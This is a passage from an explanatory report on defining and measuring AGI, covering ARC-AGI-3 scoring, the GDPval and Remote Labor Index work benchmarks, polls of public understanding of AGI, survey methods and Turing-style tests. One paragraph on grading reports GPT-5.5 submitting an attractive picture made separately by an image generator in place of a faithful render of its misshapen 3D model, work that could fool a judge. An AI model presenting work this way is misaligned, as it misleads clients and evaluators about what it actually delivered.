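The human number comes from the middle player among those who completed the level, so on a hard level, where many people give up, that player may be one of the best of the ten. Squaring the ratio penalises trial and error. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the human gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, with weights of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in a five-level game.

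Suppose an AI matches the human on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and never finishes level 5. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 3 × 0.25 + 4 × 0.25) ÷ 15, or about 32 per cent, although it completed four of the five levels. An AI that beats the human baseline on a level gets a small bonus, which can make up for inefficiency on other levels but not for unfinished ones.

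ARC Prize has changed the human standard once. At launch, according to The Decoder, the baseline was the second-best of the ten players and there was no bonus. The April version of the paper uses the middle player. The change hardly mattered in the spring, when every model scored below 1 per cent under both rules, but it could affect whether a much stronger model counts as "matching humans".

Efficiency here is measured only by the number of moves. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that a model loses no points however long it reasons between moves, but that reasoning can be expensive. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of the run in which Astra scored 99.9 per cent at about $19,000, or roughly $340 a game. Human players cost about $13 per attempt before bonuses.

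### What a full score would show

A system beats ARC-AGI-3 when it matches human efficiency, averaged over private games it has not seen before. This would be good evidence that it can explore an unfamiliar setting, work out a goal and plan how to reach it. But ARC Prize has said since the launch that it would not be "proof of achieving AGI". The games are small, follow fixed rules and have definite endings, unlike most real problems. In March, Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported Chollet's claim that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, which is a weaker claim than the headline makes.

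Under ARC Prize's definition, a test can rule out AGI but can't confirm it. People who solved a game typically did so in about eight minutes. A system that can't learn the same game isn't AGI, because it can't acquire a skill that people can. If it does learn the game, there are still countless other skills to check. ARC Prize calls the gap between AI and people a moving target and intends to keep building new tests. In practice, AGI would seem to arrive when ARC Prize can no longer devise tests that people pass and machines fail. That criterion is reasonable for a research programme but would be very awkward to use in a contract.

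Researchers even disagree about what a low score means. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that scores depend more on perception than on planning, because people see a picture where a model may get a table of numbers. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper denies that perception is the limiting factor. Its evidence is that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game when it used a harness from Duke University, with the same frames as before. On another game it scored 0 with and without the harness. But the experiment doesn't seem to settle the question, because the harness let the model write code to process what it had seen, which might be the help that a model with poor perception needs.

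### AGI as paid work

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous" systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work, so a system can qualify without being good at learning. In their surveys of AI researchers about the future of the field, Katja Grace and colleagues use the term "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. They tell respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to consider what machines could do, whether or not anyone has adopted them.

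Both definitions sound concrete, but a tester would still have to fill in a good deal:

| | OpenAI's Charter | High-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| **Occupations** | "Most" work, but no rule for counting it (by jobs, hours or wages) and no word on manual work | Every task, so one stubborn task is enough to delay it |
| **Quality** | Better than humans, with no comparison group | Better than human workers, but not whether average or best |
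| **Supervision** | "Highly autonomous", with no limit on human help | "Unaided", but somebody presumably still assigns and checks the work |
| **Cost** | No condition | Cheaper than workers, but not at whose wages, or whether correcting mistakes counts |

The cost condition alone can change the result. If a system prepared excellent tax returns for $5,000 each in computing, tax returns would count towards AGI under the Charter, but HLMI would not be achieved as long as accountants charged $300.

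### GDPval and the Remote Labor Index

In September 2025, OpenAI built GDPval, a test much closer to its Charter. The test is named after gross domestic product and covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to the US economy. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) describes 1,320 tasks based on real work products, such as a legal brief, an engineering blueprint or a nursing care plan. The professionals who wrote the tasks had 14 years of experience on average. Experts in the same occupation compare the model's work with a human professional's, and the main score is the share of comparisons that the model wins or ties.

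*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) found that the best models at its launch were "approaching industry experts" in quality. By April 2026, GPT-5.5 had scored 84.9 per cent on the test, Claude Opus 4.7 80.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 67.3, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*. The score counts ties with people as well as wins. OpenAI also chose well-paid occupations that people do mostly on computers, so even a perfect score would not measure ability at manual work such as plumbing. For both reasons, 84.9 per cent is not the share of economically valuable work at which GPT-5.5 outperforms people.

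OpenAI has since stopped publishing figures that can extend this series. The results tables in its September launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, do not include GDPval. In November it reported results on GDPval v2, an internal successor with longer projects. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher than its predecessor, but does not give either model's score.

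A month after GDPval, *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of the same name, which uses jobs that freelancers had already been paid to do. It comes from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI. The test has 240 projects in 23 fields, together worth more than $140,000 and over 6,000 hours of work, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*. The median project took a professional about 11.5 hours and cost $200, according to Scale AI. In one project, the client wants a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different cut of stone. In another, a tree-care company needs a one-minute animated advertisement to go with a voiceover it has supplied.

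Human judges compare each result with the professional's version. The "automation rate" is the share of projects where the AI's work is at least as good, by the standard of what a paying client would accept. The best system managed 2.5 per cent at launch. By July 2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8 per cent, or about 38 projects, with Claude Opus 4.8 at 8.3 and GPT-5.5 at 6.3. (The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* gives 16.1 for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.)

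Better models account for only part of that rise. The July systems also had a better harness, in which a second AI agent criticized each draft and the first one revised it. The testers allowed up to $150 of computing per project for Fable 5, and $50 for the others. The $150 limit is not far below the $200 median price of hiring a person, so even the successful projects might not meet the cost condition for HLMI.

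### Why the scores are so far apart

GPT-5.5 scored 84.9 per cent on GDPval and 6.3 per cent on the Remote Labor Index, although both tests use real professional work and count a tie as a success. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of work. GDPval leans towards documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models handle well. The Remote Labor Index's freelance projects include a lot of 3D design, video, audio and architecture, where the system has to operate specialist software and judge the result.

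Project length is a less convincing explanation. The Center for AI Safety found that success on the index did not fall as projects took humans longer. Current models took minutes to finish some digital art and coding work that would take a person hours, but they failed at transcribing music, which a professional can do quickly.

Strict grading can also lower a score sharply. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and a model meets each one 84 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Averaging over the requirements gives a score of 84 per cent, but passing only work that meets all 20 gives 0.84²⁰, or about 3 per cent. Real models show the same pattern on AA-Briefcase, a test of office projects with thousands of scattered source files. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* reports that in June 2026 Fable 5 had the highest pass rate on individual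 criteria but met all of them on only 3 per cent of tasks. Clients judge freelance work by something closer to the strict standard. Fable 5's ring was much better than earlier attempts, but no client would have accepted it as finished because the prongs holding the stone were crude.

Finally, the score depends on who grades the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge in place of human graders, GPT-5.5's automation rate rose from 6.3 to 17.9 per cent. One of GPT-5.5's submissions shows how a judge can make a mistake. A client had asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, based on a 3D model. GPT-5.5 produced a misshapen model and made an attractive picture separately with an image generator. A judge would have to open the 3D file to notice. Human experts grading a subset of GDPval agreed with each other only 71 per cent of the time, according to Under30CEO's *AI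 Benchmarks Reality Check*.

### Do puzzles predict useful work?

ARC Prize can argue that its tests of learning new skills track practical advances in AI. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper says ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark to pinpoint the arrival of models that reason before they answer, and it links progress on ARC-AGI-2 to the success of AI coding tools. But these are only two examples, and both were identified in hindsight.

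Comparisons between models give less support to the idea that ARC-AGI-3 scores predict performance at work. In OpenAI's September tables, Claude Opus 5 scores 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 7.8. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional assignments with several steps, they score 55.5 and 53.6, a much smaller difference than their ARC-AGI-3 scores would suggest. Sol had also solved long-standing open problems in mathematics, and OpenAI was puzzled that it did so badly on ARC-AGI-3.

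OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes Sol's low original score to running without two settings, which let it keep its earlier reasoning and condense long sessions. If that's right, the original score understated Sol's ability to learn, and the mismatch between that score and its work is weaker evidence about puzzles in general. Two models are too few to settle the matter either way. For now, a low score on ARC-AGI-3 seems a poor reason to conclude that a system is useless at work, and a high score isn't enough to show that it's useful without tests of the work itself.

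### Do tasks add up to a job?

Tests of paid work also leave out important parts of most jobs. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, expect progress on GDPval and the Remote Labor Index to go along with real usefulness. But they argue that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores would not imply the automation of whole professions. A freelancer gets a brief from a client who has already decided what is needed, whereas a good part of the work in most jobs is finding out what needs doing, getting information from the people who have it, and noticing when the plan no longer makes sense.

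The research firm SemiAnalysis objects that GDPval supplies every necessary detail in the prompt. In November 2026 it released GDPx, whose finance test gives a model about 2,000 files from a mock company takeover and requires it to find the relevant facts, as a junior associate would. According to Under30CEO, the best model overall completed 12 per cent of GDPx, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law. The tasks are also longer and harder than GDPval's, so the low scores can't be attributed only to the need to search. But they suggest that a model scoring 84.9 per cent on GDPval is still far from able to replace a junior associate.

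AI researchers seem to share the intuition that jobs are harder than tasks. Grace and colleagues also ask when machines will be able to do every occupation, and in their 2023 survey the typical answer was decades later than for HLMI. This is odd, because a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every job. Either respondents think jobs contain something that a list of tasks leaves out, or the question's wording strongly affects their answers.

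A good reply to this objection is that employers can reorganise jobs. A firm could have one person collect the documents and define the tasks for 20 AI agents, and most of the old jobs would disappear even though no agent could do a whole job. But the agents would not clearly meet the Charter's definition, since a system that depends on someone to set up its work is hardly "highly autonomous".

The two kinds of definition differ most clearly over whether the system itself has to do the learning. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues that current models can automate any field for which they have enough background knowledge and an exact way to check answers, and that companies will pay to create these conditions one field at a time. If a company did this for one occupation after another until its system outperformed people at most paid work, it would have built AGI according to the Charter. The system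 might still be a poor learner by Chollet's standard, because its developers had to prepare it for each occupation and would have to do so again whenever the work changed. An employer who only needs invoices processed may not care about this difference, but anyone who expects AGI to cope with a new job as a new employee does would want to see it start one and to know how much practice it needed before its work was good enough to pay for.

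## What does the public expect of AGI, and how could that be measured?

A survey could find out whether people expect AGI to learn a new job the way a new employee does. Brockman's phrase "most people's AGI threshold" presupposes that such a threshold exists, and the AI researcher Andrew Ng has proposed a test based on his own account of what the public means by AGI. But no published survey of a representative sample appears to have asked people what they mean by the term, and none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have asked whether AGI exists. Pollsters have mostly defined AGI for people and then asked what they think about it.

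### What pollsters have asked

Sociologist Jason Jones and computer scientist Steven Skiena, both at Stony Brook University in New York, surveyed nearly 500 American adults in March 2021 and a different group of nearly 500 in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT came out. According to *What does the American public really think of AI?* (2024), they described AGI as a computer system able to perform any intellectual task that a human can. They asked respondents whether people could build such a system, whether they should, and whether it should have the same rights as a human.

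*Attitudes Toward Artificial General Intelligence* (Jones and Skiena, 2024) reports the results of two surveys, the first conducted in 2021. In both, people agreed most strongly that AGI was possible, agreed more weakly that anyone should build it, and mostly disagreed that it should have human rights. Belief that AGI was possible and opposition to giving it rights both grew between the surveys. Part of that change may be due to a switch of platform. Google closed the survey service used in 2021, so the researchers moved to Prolific, where people sign up to take part in paid online studies. These volunteers may be more comfortable with technology than other adults, which could by itself raise belief that AGI is possible.

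The same month, the polling company Morning Consult asked 2,203 US adults how much they had seen, read or heard about AGI (*National Tracking Poll #2304010*, 2023). Of these, 18 per cent answered "a lot", 41 per cent "some", 22 per cent "not much" and 18 per cent "nothing at all". The question explained that AGI is the ability of a machine to "perform any tasks that a human is capable of", so someone who had only seen a film about an intelligent robot could truthfully say they had heard something about it. This may be why reported awareness was surprisingly high for a technical term, even though 67 per cent of the same people had not used any AI application in the past month.

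In 2023, the Sentience Institute, a research organisation that studies attitudes to digital minds, asked Americans when AGI, human-level AI and artificial superintelligence would exist, deliberately leaving all three terms undefined. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports a sample of 1,099 adults for this part of the survey. The median forecasts were two years for AGI and five years for each of the others, according to the institute's *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*.

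These forecasts are the nearest thing to evidence about what the public means by AGI. They put AGI three years before human-level AI, which is impossible if AGI requires human-level ability. The forecasts fit two possible explanations. People may take "general" to mean "does lots of different things", which chatbots already did in 2023. Or many respondents may never have heard any of the terms and guessed from how they sounded, since "human-level" and "super" both sound further off than "general".

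Later figures don't help much. A poll by the British company Public First (2025) found that just over 21 per cent of Americans expected AGI before the end of the decade. If the Sentience Institute's medians reflected settled opinion, about half of Americans in 2023 expected it by 2025, and it's hard to believe that so many of them pushed their expectations back so far in two years. The form of the question probably explains more of the difference than any change of opinion. Respondents who have no idea when AGI will come lower the share who expect it by 2030, but if they have to give a date, their guesses count towards the median.

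The declarations of September 2026 would have been a good occasion to ask people directly about AGI. Two weeks after Astra's launch, YouGov interviewed 2,051 US adults about AI for CBS News. *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports their views on jobs, medical discoveries, competition with China and the risk of AI models acting on their own, but doesn't mention AGI.

### A definition in the question

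The 2021 and 2023 results on AGI are not evidence of what the public means by the word, because respondents were given a description of the technology. Jones and Skiena were right to describe it, since they wanted to know what people think of that particular technology. If a pollster asked, "Should anyone build a zorp, which is a flying machine that carries one commuter?", the answers would be evidence of people's attitude to flying commuters, but not of what "zorp" means to them, because the pollster supplied the meaning.

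The descriptions also differ enough to change which systems would count:

| Survey | What respondents learned about AGI | Could a system without a body qualify? | Could a system that is only good at science qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Skiena | It can do any intellectual task a human can | Yes | No |
| Morning Consult | It can do any task a human can | No | No |
| *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) | It is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists | Perhaps, if research needs no hands | Yes |
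| Sentience Institute | Nothing | Depends on the respondent | Depends on the respondent |

The third survey went to AI professionals, about a tenth of whom replied. Its author chose the definition to give them all a concrete benchmark, which is sensible for comparing forecasts. But a reader who sees three headlines about when people expect "AGI" could not tell that the three groups of respondents had different machines in mind.

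Pollsters' definitions of AGI can be hard to tell from their definitions of ordinary AI. Quinnipiac University (2026) told its respondents that AI enables computers to "complete tasks that humans typically do", such as creating text and making decisions. Morning Consult's definition of AGI differs mainly in the word "any", which an inattentive respondent could easily miss. News reports blur the terms further. PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI* covers a question about delaying "super intelligence" but describes it as specifically about AGI.

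Asking people whether they agree with a definition of AGI may not show what they understand by the term, because people tend to agree with definitions. In a survey on AI in African health care, *Nteasee* (2024) found that between 81 and 96 per cent of respondents from the general population accepted the supplied definitions of AI, machine learning, fairness and bias. Those definitions may have been good, but respondents might have accepted different ones just as willingly. A pollster could check by giving each half of the sample one of two incompatible definitions of AGI, such as one that includes physical work and one that excludes it. If 85 per cent agreed in both halves, their agreement would be weak evidence of what they understand by AGI.

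### Asking people in their own words

An open question avoids the problem, because respondents have to come up with the answer themselves. Researchers could simply ask, "What would a computer system have to be able to do before you would call it artificial general intelligence?" and offer a visible "I don't know" option. They then sort the answers into categories, a step called coding.

In February 2026, Pew Research Center asked 5,119 US adults what technology first comes to mind when they think of AI. *What do Americans think AI is?* (2026) reports that 29 per cent mentioned chatbots, 8 per cent robots and science fiction, 7 per cent images and videos, and 6 per cent generative AI or language models. No other category got more than 4 per cent. Answers varied this much even though 96 per cent of adults have heard of AI, so answers about AGI would presumably vary more.

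Survey answers about AGI would also depend on the setting. *Welcome to the Brave New World* (2025) describes two national US surveys of lay definitions of AI, one about the workplace and one about everyday life, each with open and closed questions. Workers defined AI in terms of efficiency and automation, while the general public connected it with a wide range of everyday technologies. The surveys concerned AI, not AGI, but if a questionnaire opens with ten questions about jobs, the answers to an eleventh about AGI will probably be about jobs as well.

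Coding open-ended survey answers, or sorting them into categories, takes judgement. In *From tools to thieves* (2025), people completed comparisons for AI, and the researchers grouped these under headings such as "animal", "brain" and "folklore". One respondent compared AI to an intelligent baby that "knows everything, but also needs to continuously learn". In a survey about AGI, that answer could count towards knowledge, learning or both, and the choice affects which ability the public seems to care about. The usual safeguard is to write down the categories in advance, have two people code the answers separately, and publish how often they agreed.

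The order of the questions also matters. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (2026), a survey of 200 US adults, asked people to describe social intelligence in their own words before showing them the researchers' list of its dimensions. But the respondents had already read a short definition of social intelligence and looked at pictures of chatbots and robots, which may have influenced their descriptions. An AGI survey should ask the open question before showing respondents anything that explains the term.

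Open questions are limited because people mention only what occurs to them. Someone who writes "think like a human" may also believe that AGI must be able to cook dinner, and would say so if asked. People who leave out an ability haven't necessarily rejected it, so the open answers are most useful for writing a second survey that asks everyone about the same abilities.

### Which systems would people call AGI?

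In that second survey, respondents would read short descriptions of imaginary systems and say whether each one is AGI. The researchers would include or leave out each ability at random, so with a large enough sample, differences in the answers would be unlikely to be due to luck and could be attributed to the abilities. Social scientists have used this kind of experiment for decades on subjects such as fair pay, but none on AGI has turned up.

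The descriptions should cover what a system does, not how it works. *How do people think AI works?* (2026), an analysis of an August 2025 survey of 2,301 US adults, found that 45 per cent believed a chatbot looks up the exact answer in a database, while only 28 per cent knew that it predicts which words should come next. Regular users did no better. A description in technical terms would mean different things to these groups, but "prepares a company's tax return without help" should mean roughly the same to all of them.

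Suppose the experiment varies three abilities and the answers fit a simple model. The numbers here are invented. The model adds up log-odds because any total converts back to a share between 0 and 100 per cent. If 80 per cent of people say yes, the odds are 80 to 20, or 4, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of 4, about 1.4. A share of 50 per cent has log-odds of 0, and smaller shares have negative log-odds.

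log-odds of saying "AGI" = −3 + 2 (if it does most office work) + 1.5 (if it learns a new job from instruction) + 1 (if it does physical work)

share saying "AGI" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−log-odds))

| Office work | Learns a new job | Physical work | Log-odds | Share saying "AGI" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | −3 | 5% |
| No | No | Yes | −2 | 12% |
| No | Yes | No | −1.5 | 18% |
| Yes | No | No | −1 | 27% |
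| No | Yes | Yes | −0.5 | 38% |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0 | 50% |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.5 | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.5 | 82% |

If a system can do only office work, 27 per cent of people consider it AGI. The share rises to 62 per cent if the system can also learn, and to 82 per cent if it can do physical work as well. An ability's effect can depend heavily on which others the system already has. Physical work adds 20 percentage points for a system that has the other two abilities, but only 7 for one that has neither. A pollster who asked about physical work only in systems without the other two would wrongly conclude that hardly anyone cares about it.

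The model also gives each ability a fixed weight, regardless of which others the system has, but people may not judge that way. For example, they might count office work only if the system can also learn. Researchers can check this by comparing the model's predicted shares with the raw shares for each description, but they need a large sample. If 1,000 people each judge one of the eight descriptions, about 125 see each, so a raw share of 62 per cent has a margin of error of about 8 points.

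The survey can't settle whether AGI has to do physical work until somebody has chosen what share of the public amounts to a shared understanding. In this example, 62 per cent accept as AGI a system that does office work and learns. The public therefore thinks that AGI needs no body if the rule is a simple majority, but thinks the reverse if the rule is two-thirds. Whoever chooses the rule should do so before seeing the results.

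High agreement about the strongest system isn't enough either. If 82 per cent called it AGI but 60 per cent said the same of a pocket calculator, people would just be inclined to say yes. The invented result looks like evidence of a real concept partly because only 5 per cent accept the system with none of the three abilities as AGI.

A survey in which 62 per cent of people call a system AGI could reflect two very different publics. In one, people hold two rival meanings of the word, so 62 per cent are sure that the system is AGI and 38 per cent are sure it isn't. In the other, the word barely has a meaning, so nobody has a firm view and each person has a 62 per cent chance of saying yes on any given day. Asking the same people again a month later would distinguish the two. Nearly everyone in the first public would repeat their answer, but only about 53 per cent of the second would (0.62²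 + 0.38²).

### Borrowing from trademark and advertising disputes

Courts have long had to decide what ordinary people understand by a word, and they often rely on surveys. In a 1975 American case, the chemical company DuPont needed to show that "Teflon" was still a brand name and had not become the ordinary word for non-stick coatings. Its interviewers explained the difference between brand names and common names, using other products as examples, and then asked people to classify a list of words. Sixty-eight per cent called Teflon a brand name and 31 per cent a common name. The interviewers taught people how to sort the words without telling them where Teflon belonged, and a survey about AGI needs to do the same.

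Surveys used in disputes over misleading advertisements include a control group. One group sees the advertisement, another sees it without the disputed claim, and both answer the same questions. The difference between their answers measures the effect of the claim. Without the control group, the advertiser would get the blame for mistaken beliefs people already held.

This design suits AGI well because it measures what the word leads people to expect without requiring anyone to define it. Suppose two randomly chosen groups read the same announcement of a new AI product, except that one version calls it "AGI" and the other "our most capable model". Each person then says whether they would expect the product to learn a new job from instructions. If 58 per cent of the first group and 35 per cent of the second say yes (again, invented figures), the word has raised the share expecting this by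 23 percentage points. The 35 per cent are people who would expect as much from any impressive AI product.

The law also suggests that the share that matters depends on the purpose. American courts look for something like a majority when deciding what a word chiefly means. When deciding whether people are confusing one brand with another, they have sometimes accepted about 15 per cent after subtracting the control group's rate, since a trader can do harm by misleading a minority. By analogy, a 62 per cent majority might be enough to report that most people would call a system AGI, but it wouldn't clear a company of misleading buyers if it sold the system under that name, because the other 38 per cent might be paying for something they don't get.

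### Panels that learn about AGI first

One objection to all these surveys is that respondents have spent perhaps a minute on the subject. James Fishkin, a political scientist at Stanford, developed an alternative called deliberative polling. A random sample of citizens answers a questionnaire, reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions experts who disagree with one another, and then answers the same questionnaire again. For AGI, the questionnaire could use the eight descriptions above.

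Panel members' answers before and after the briefing would have different uses. Their first answers show what people expect when they see the term "AGI" in an advertisement. Their later answers show what people might come to think after considering, for example, that a system could do excellent office work and still be unable to remember what happened yesterday. A pollster who published only the later answers as "what the public expects" would mislead readers, because most people will never sit on a panel.

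The results also depend heavily on who writes the briefing. A panel briefed mainly by Chollet would probably come to care more about learning, and one briefed mainly by economists more about paid work. Organisers could test this with two panels given different briefings and a third group that answers the questionnaire twice with no briefing in between. If the two panels' answers grew further apart, their "informed" views of AGI would largely reflect who had briefed them.

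### Do people have a view to measure?

Low awareness is the most basic threat to any of these surveys. In 2024 somebody asked 38 people at NeurIPS, one of the largest AI research conferences, what AGI stands for, and only 24 answered correctly. A few of the others guessed "artificial generative intelligence", and one guessed "Amazon general intelligence". The count was casual, and even if the sample had been random, the true share could be anywhere from about 47 to 77 per cent. Some people may also have pretended not to know because they disliked the term or didn't want to talk to a stranger.

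Still, the figure of 63 per cent is hard to reconcile with Morning Consult's finding a year and a half earlier that 59 per cent of ordinary Americans had heard at least "some" about AGI. It isn't plausible that the general public was nearly as familiar with the term as people at an AI conference. The most likely explanation is that the conference survey tested people's knowledge, while Morning Consult gave people a definition and asked how much they had heard.

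A survey about another abbreviation, "LLM", gives a better idea of how well the public knows AI jargon. In April 2026, YouGov (2026) told 1,000 Americans that ChatGPT and Claude are built on LLMs and asked what the letters stand for. Thirty-four per cent correctly answered "large language model", and 48 per cent weren't sure. Even among people who use AI every day, only 41 per cent answered correctly. People can have expectations of a technology without knowing its initials, so an AGI survey should spell out the name and report separately on those who had never heard of it.

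People often answer questions they have never thought about. In an American study from the late 1970s, about a third of respondents gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had made up. The YouGov survey asked people to rank several animals by how "AI-like" they are. A quarter put ants first, and half put llamas last. YouGov took this as a sign that the public thinks of AI in terms of networks and coordination. It seems more likely that very few people had a view on this before the survey, and that respondents came up with something sensible when asked.

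Answers made up on the spot can still follow a pattern, which makes them hard to detect. The neat ordering of the Sentience Institute's forecasts may be an example. To detect such answers, a pollster can ask the same people twice or include an invented term, such as "artificial modular intelligence", among the real ones. If 30 per cent of respondents claim to have heard of it, a similar share of those who claim to have heard of AGI may be bluffing too.

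### Company marketing, translation and other countries

An AI company can change what the public expects of AGI. If OpenAI tells hundreds of millions of users that they are in the AGI era, some of them will start using "AGI" to mean whatever OpenAI currently sells. In a survey the following month, more people would count Astra as AGI, although Astra had not improved. Pollsters can have the same effect by accident. Before asking whether existing tools could achieve AGI, Morning Consult told respondents that some technology companies had claimed to see signs of it.

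The experiment with imaginary systems can measure this influence by including the maker's claim as one more feature of the description. Half the respondents would read that the company calls its system AGI. If that sentence added 0.5 to the log-odds, the share accepting the system that does office work and learns would rise from 62 to 73 per cent, even though its abilities were the same. Researchers could then remove the effect of the claim from the result, but not the effect of years of advertising that respondents had seen before the survey.

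AI researchers' views aren't a neutral standard to compare the public's with. *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models* (2025) found that researchers were generally sceptical about calling current language models intelligent, but those who considered creating intelligent systems one of their goals were more likely to call them that.

Nearly all of the evidence so far comes from the United States, and a threshold for "most people" would have to include the rest of the world. Surveys on that scale are practical, since YouGov has polled almost 25,000 people in 12 countries about AI and technology regulation. Finding comparable samples is harder. *Nteasee* screened for people with some knowledge of AI, and acknowledges that this biased the results against people with less education and less awareness of it. If one country's sample is drawn only from AI users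 and another's from everyone with a telephone, their views on AGI could differ for reasons unrelated to culture.

Translation is another problem when comparing countries. The usual Chinese term for AGI, 通用人工智能, can also mean "general-purpose AI", which many people would apply to an ordinary chatbot. A Chinese sample might therefore accept much weaker systems as AGI than an American one would, even if people in both countries had the same hopes for the technology. Descriptions of abilities should translate more reliably than the term, so researchers could at least see whether the two samples rank the systems in the same order.

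### Does AGI have to be conscious?

Some people may refuse to call any machine AGI unless it has feelings. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 825 US adults and 582 AI researchers in May 2024 about whether AI could have experiences, such as seeing things or feeling pain. Most of the adults thought an AI would need such experience to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books. Among the researchers, there was no majority for this view on any ability in the survey.

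This matters for the meaning of AGI because many people would presumably expect AGI to be able to do those jobs. The survey's median member of the public gave a 5 per cent chance that AI systems already had subjective experience, and a 25 per cent chance that they never would. If someone believes that judging requires feelings and that machines have none, no improvement in how well a system decides cases would convince them that it is really judging.

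A survey could measure how common this view is by adding a sentence to some of the descriptions, such as "Scientists agree that it has no feelings or experiences." If that sharply lowered the share of respondents answering "AGI", the public's idea of AGI would include something that neither a puzzle benchmark nor a test of office work can detect. Dreksler and colleagues found that the median respondent in both groups saw a 60 per cent chance that, if an AI did have subjective experience, we would be able to tell.

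### Expectations that move as AI improves

Researchers use the term "AI effect" for the habit of no longer counting something as intelligence once a machine can do it. Chess is the standard example. People long regarded it as a supreme test of the mind, but after a computer beat the world champion in 1997, many concluded that chess had always needed only fast calculation. If the same thing happens with AGI, the public will keep raising its threshold as machines improve. Agüera y Arcas's impression that many people now use "AGI" to mean superintelligence suggests that this may already be happening.

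No survey has tracked what the public means by AGI over time, so the evidence is indirect. The share of Americans who say they have heard a lot about AI rose from 26 per cent in 2022 to 48 per cent in 2026, according to Pew Research Center, although it changed the question slightly in the last round. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University found that a slight majority thought AI was developing faster than they had expected. YouGov asks twice a year whether robots will ever surpass human intelligence, and Our World in Data tracks the answers. They can show whether people are becoming more or less impressed with AI, but not whether people have changed their minds about the machines or about what intelligence is.

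The experiment with imaginary systems could separate the two if researchers repeated it every year with exactly the same descriptions. Suppose that after a year in which chatbots became much better at office work, the starting value in the invented model had dropped from −3 to −4 and nothing else had changed. The share of people who call the system with all three abilities AGI would fall from 82 to 62 per cent. For the system that does office work and learns, it would fall from 62 to 38 per cent, so most people would no longer call it AGI. Marketing could also raise these shares. A company claiming to have met the public's expectations would have to say which year's expectations it meant, and it would have an incentive to choose the year when they were lowest.

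## How would a test of public expectations be run?

In *How to Test for Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), a New Year letter in his newsletter, Andrew Ng proposes a test that does not start with a survey, which he calls the Turing-AGI Test. A judge designs several days of work and keeps the plan secret until the test begins. The test subject is either an AI system or a skilled professional, and gets a computer with internet access and software such as a web browser and Zoom. In Ng's example, the subject trains as a call-centre operator and then takes calls, with feedback along the way, much as a remote worker without a webcam would. The AI system passes if it does the work as well as a skilled human.

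Ng says his test fits the popular idea of AGI, because the public takes the term to mean computers that are as intelligent as people and can do most or all knowledge work. He offers no survey or other measurement to support this. If most people expect AGI to pass the test, a machine that fails is not what they have in mind. But they might not consider a machine that passes to be AGI, since they might also expect AGI to cook dinner or have feelings. Pollsters could find out by describing a system that passes the test and asking people whether it is AGI.

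Nobody appears to have run the Turing-AGI Test, so the best evidence about how it might go comes from older tests in which people judge machines.

### From fooling a judge to doing a job

In the imitation game, which Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with two hidden contestants and has to say which is which. In the first version, a man pretends to be a woman and a woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the interrogator would be wrong as often as with the man. Both Turing's test and Ng's therefore compare the machine with a person doing the same task.

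Turing also predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the contestants correctly after five minutes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* points out that whether a machine that fooled interrogators this often would thereby show any thought or intelligence is a separate question. *A Rigorous Turing Test* (Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues, 2025) argues that the organisers of a 2014 event mistook the prediction for a pass mark when they announced that the chatbot Eugene Goostman had passed. Its makers had presented it as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, so judges may have forgiven its limited conversation.

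The Loebner Prize was an annual contest based on the imitation game that ran from 1991 to 2019. The best chatbot each year won a bronze medal. According to *What is AGI?* (2013), by the AI safety non-profit MIRI, a silver medal required fooling half the judges in typed conversation, and the $100,000 gold medal also required handling sound and pictures. No chatbot won silver or gold. Ng complains that simulated typing errors seemed to help a program fool the judges, perhaps more than intelligence did.

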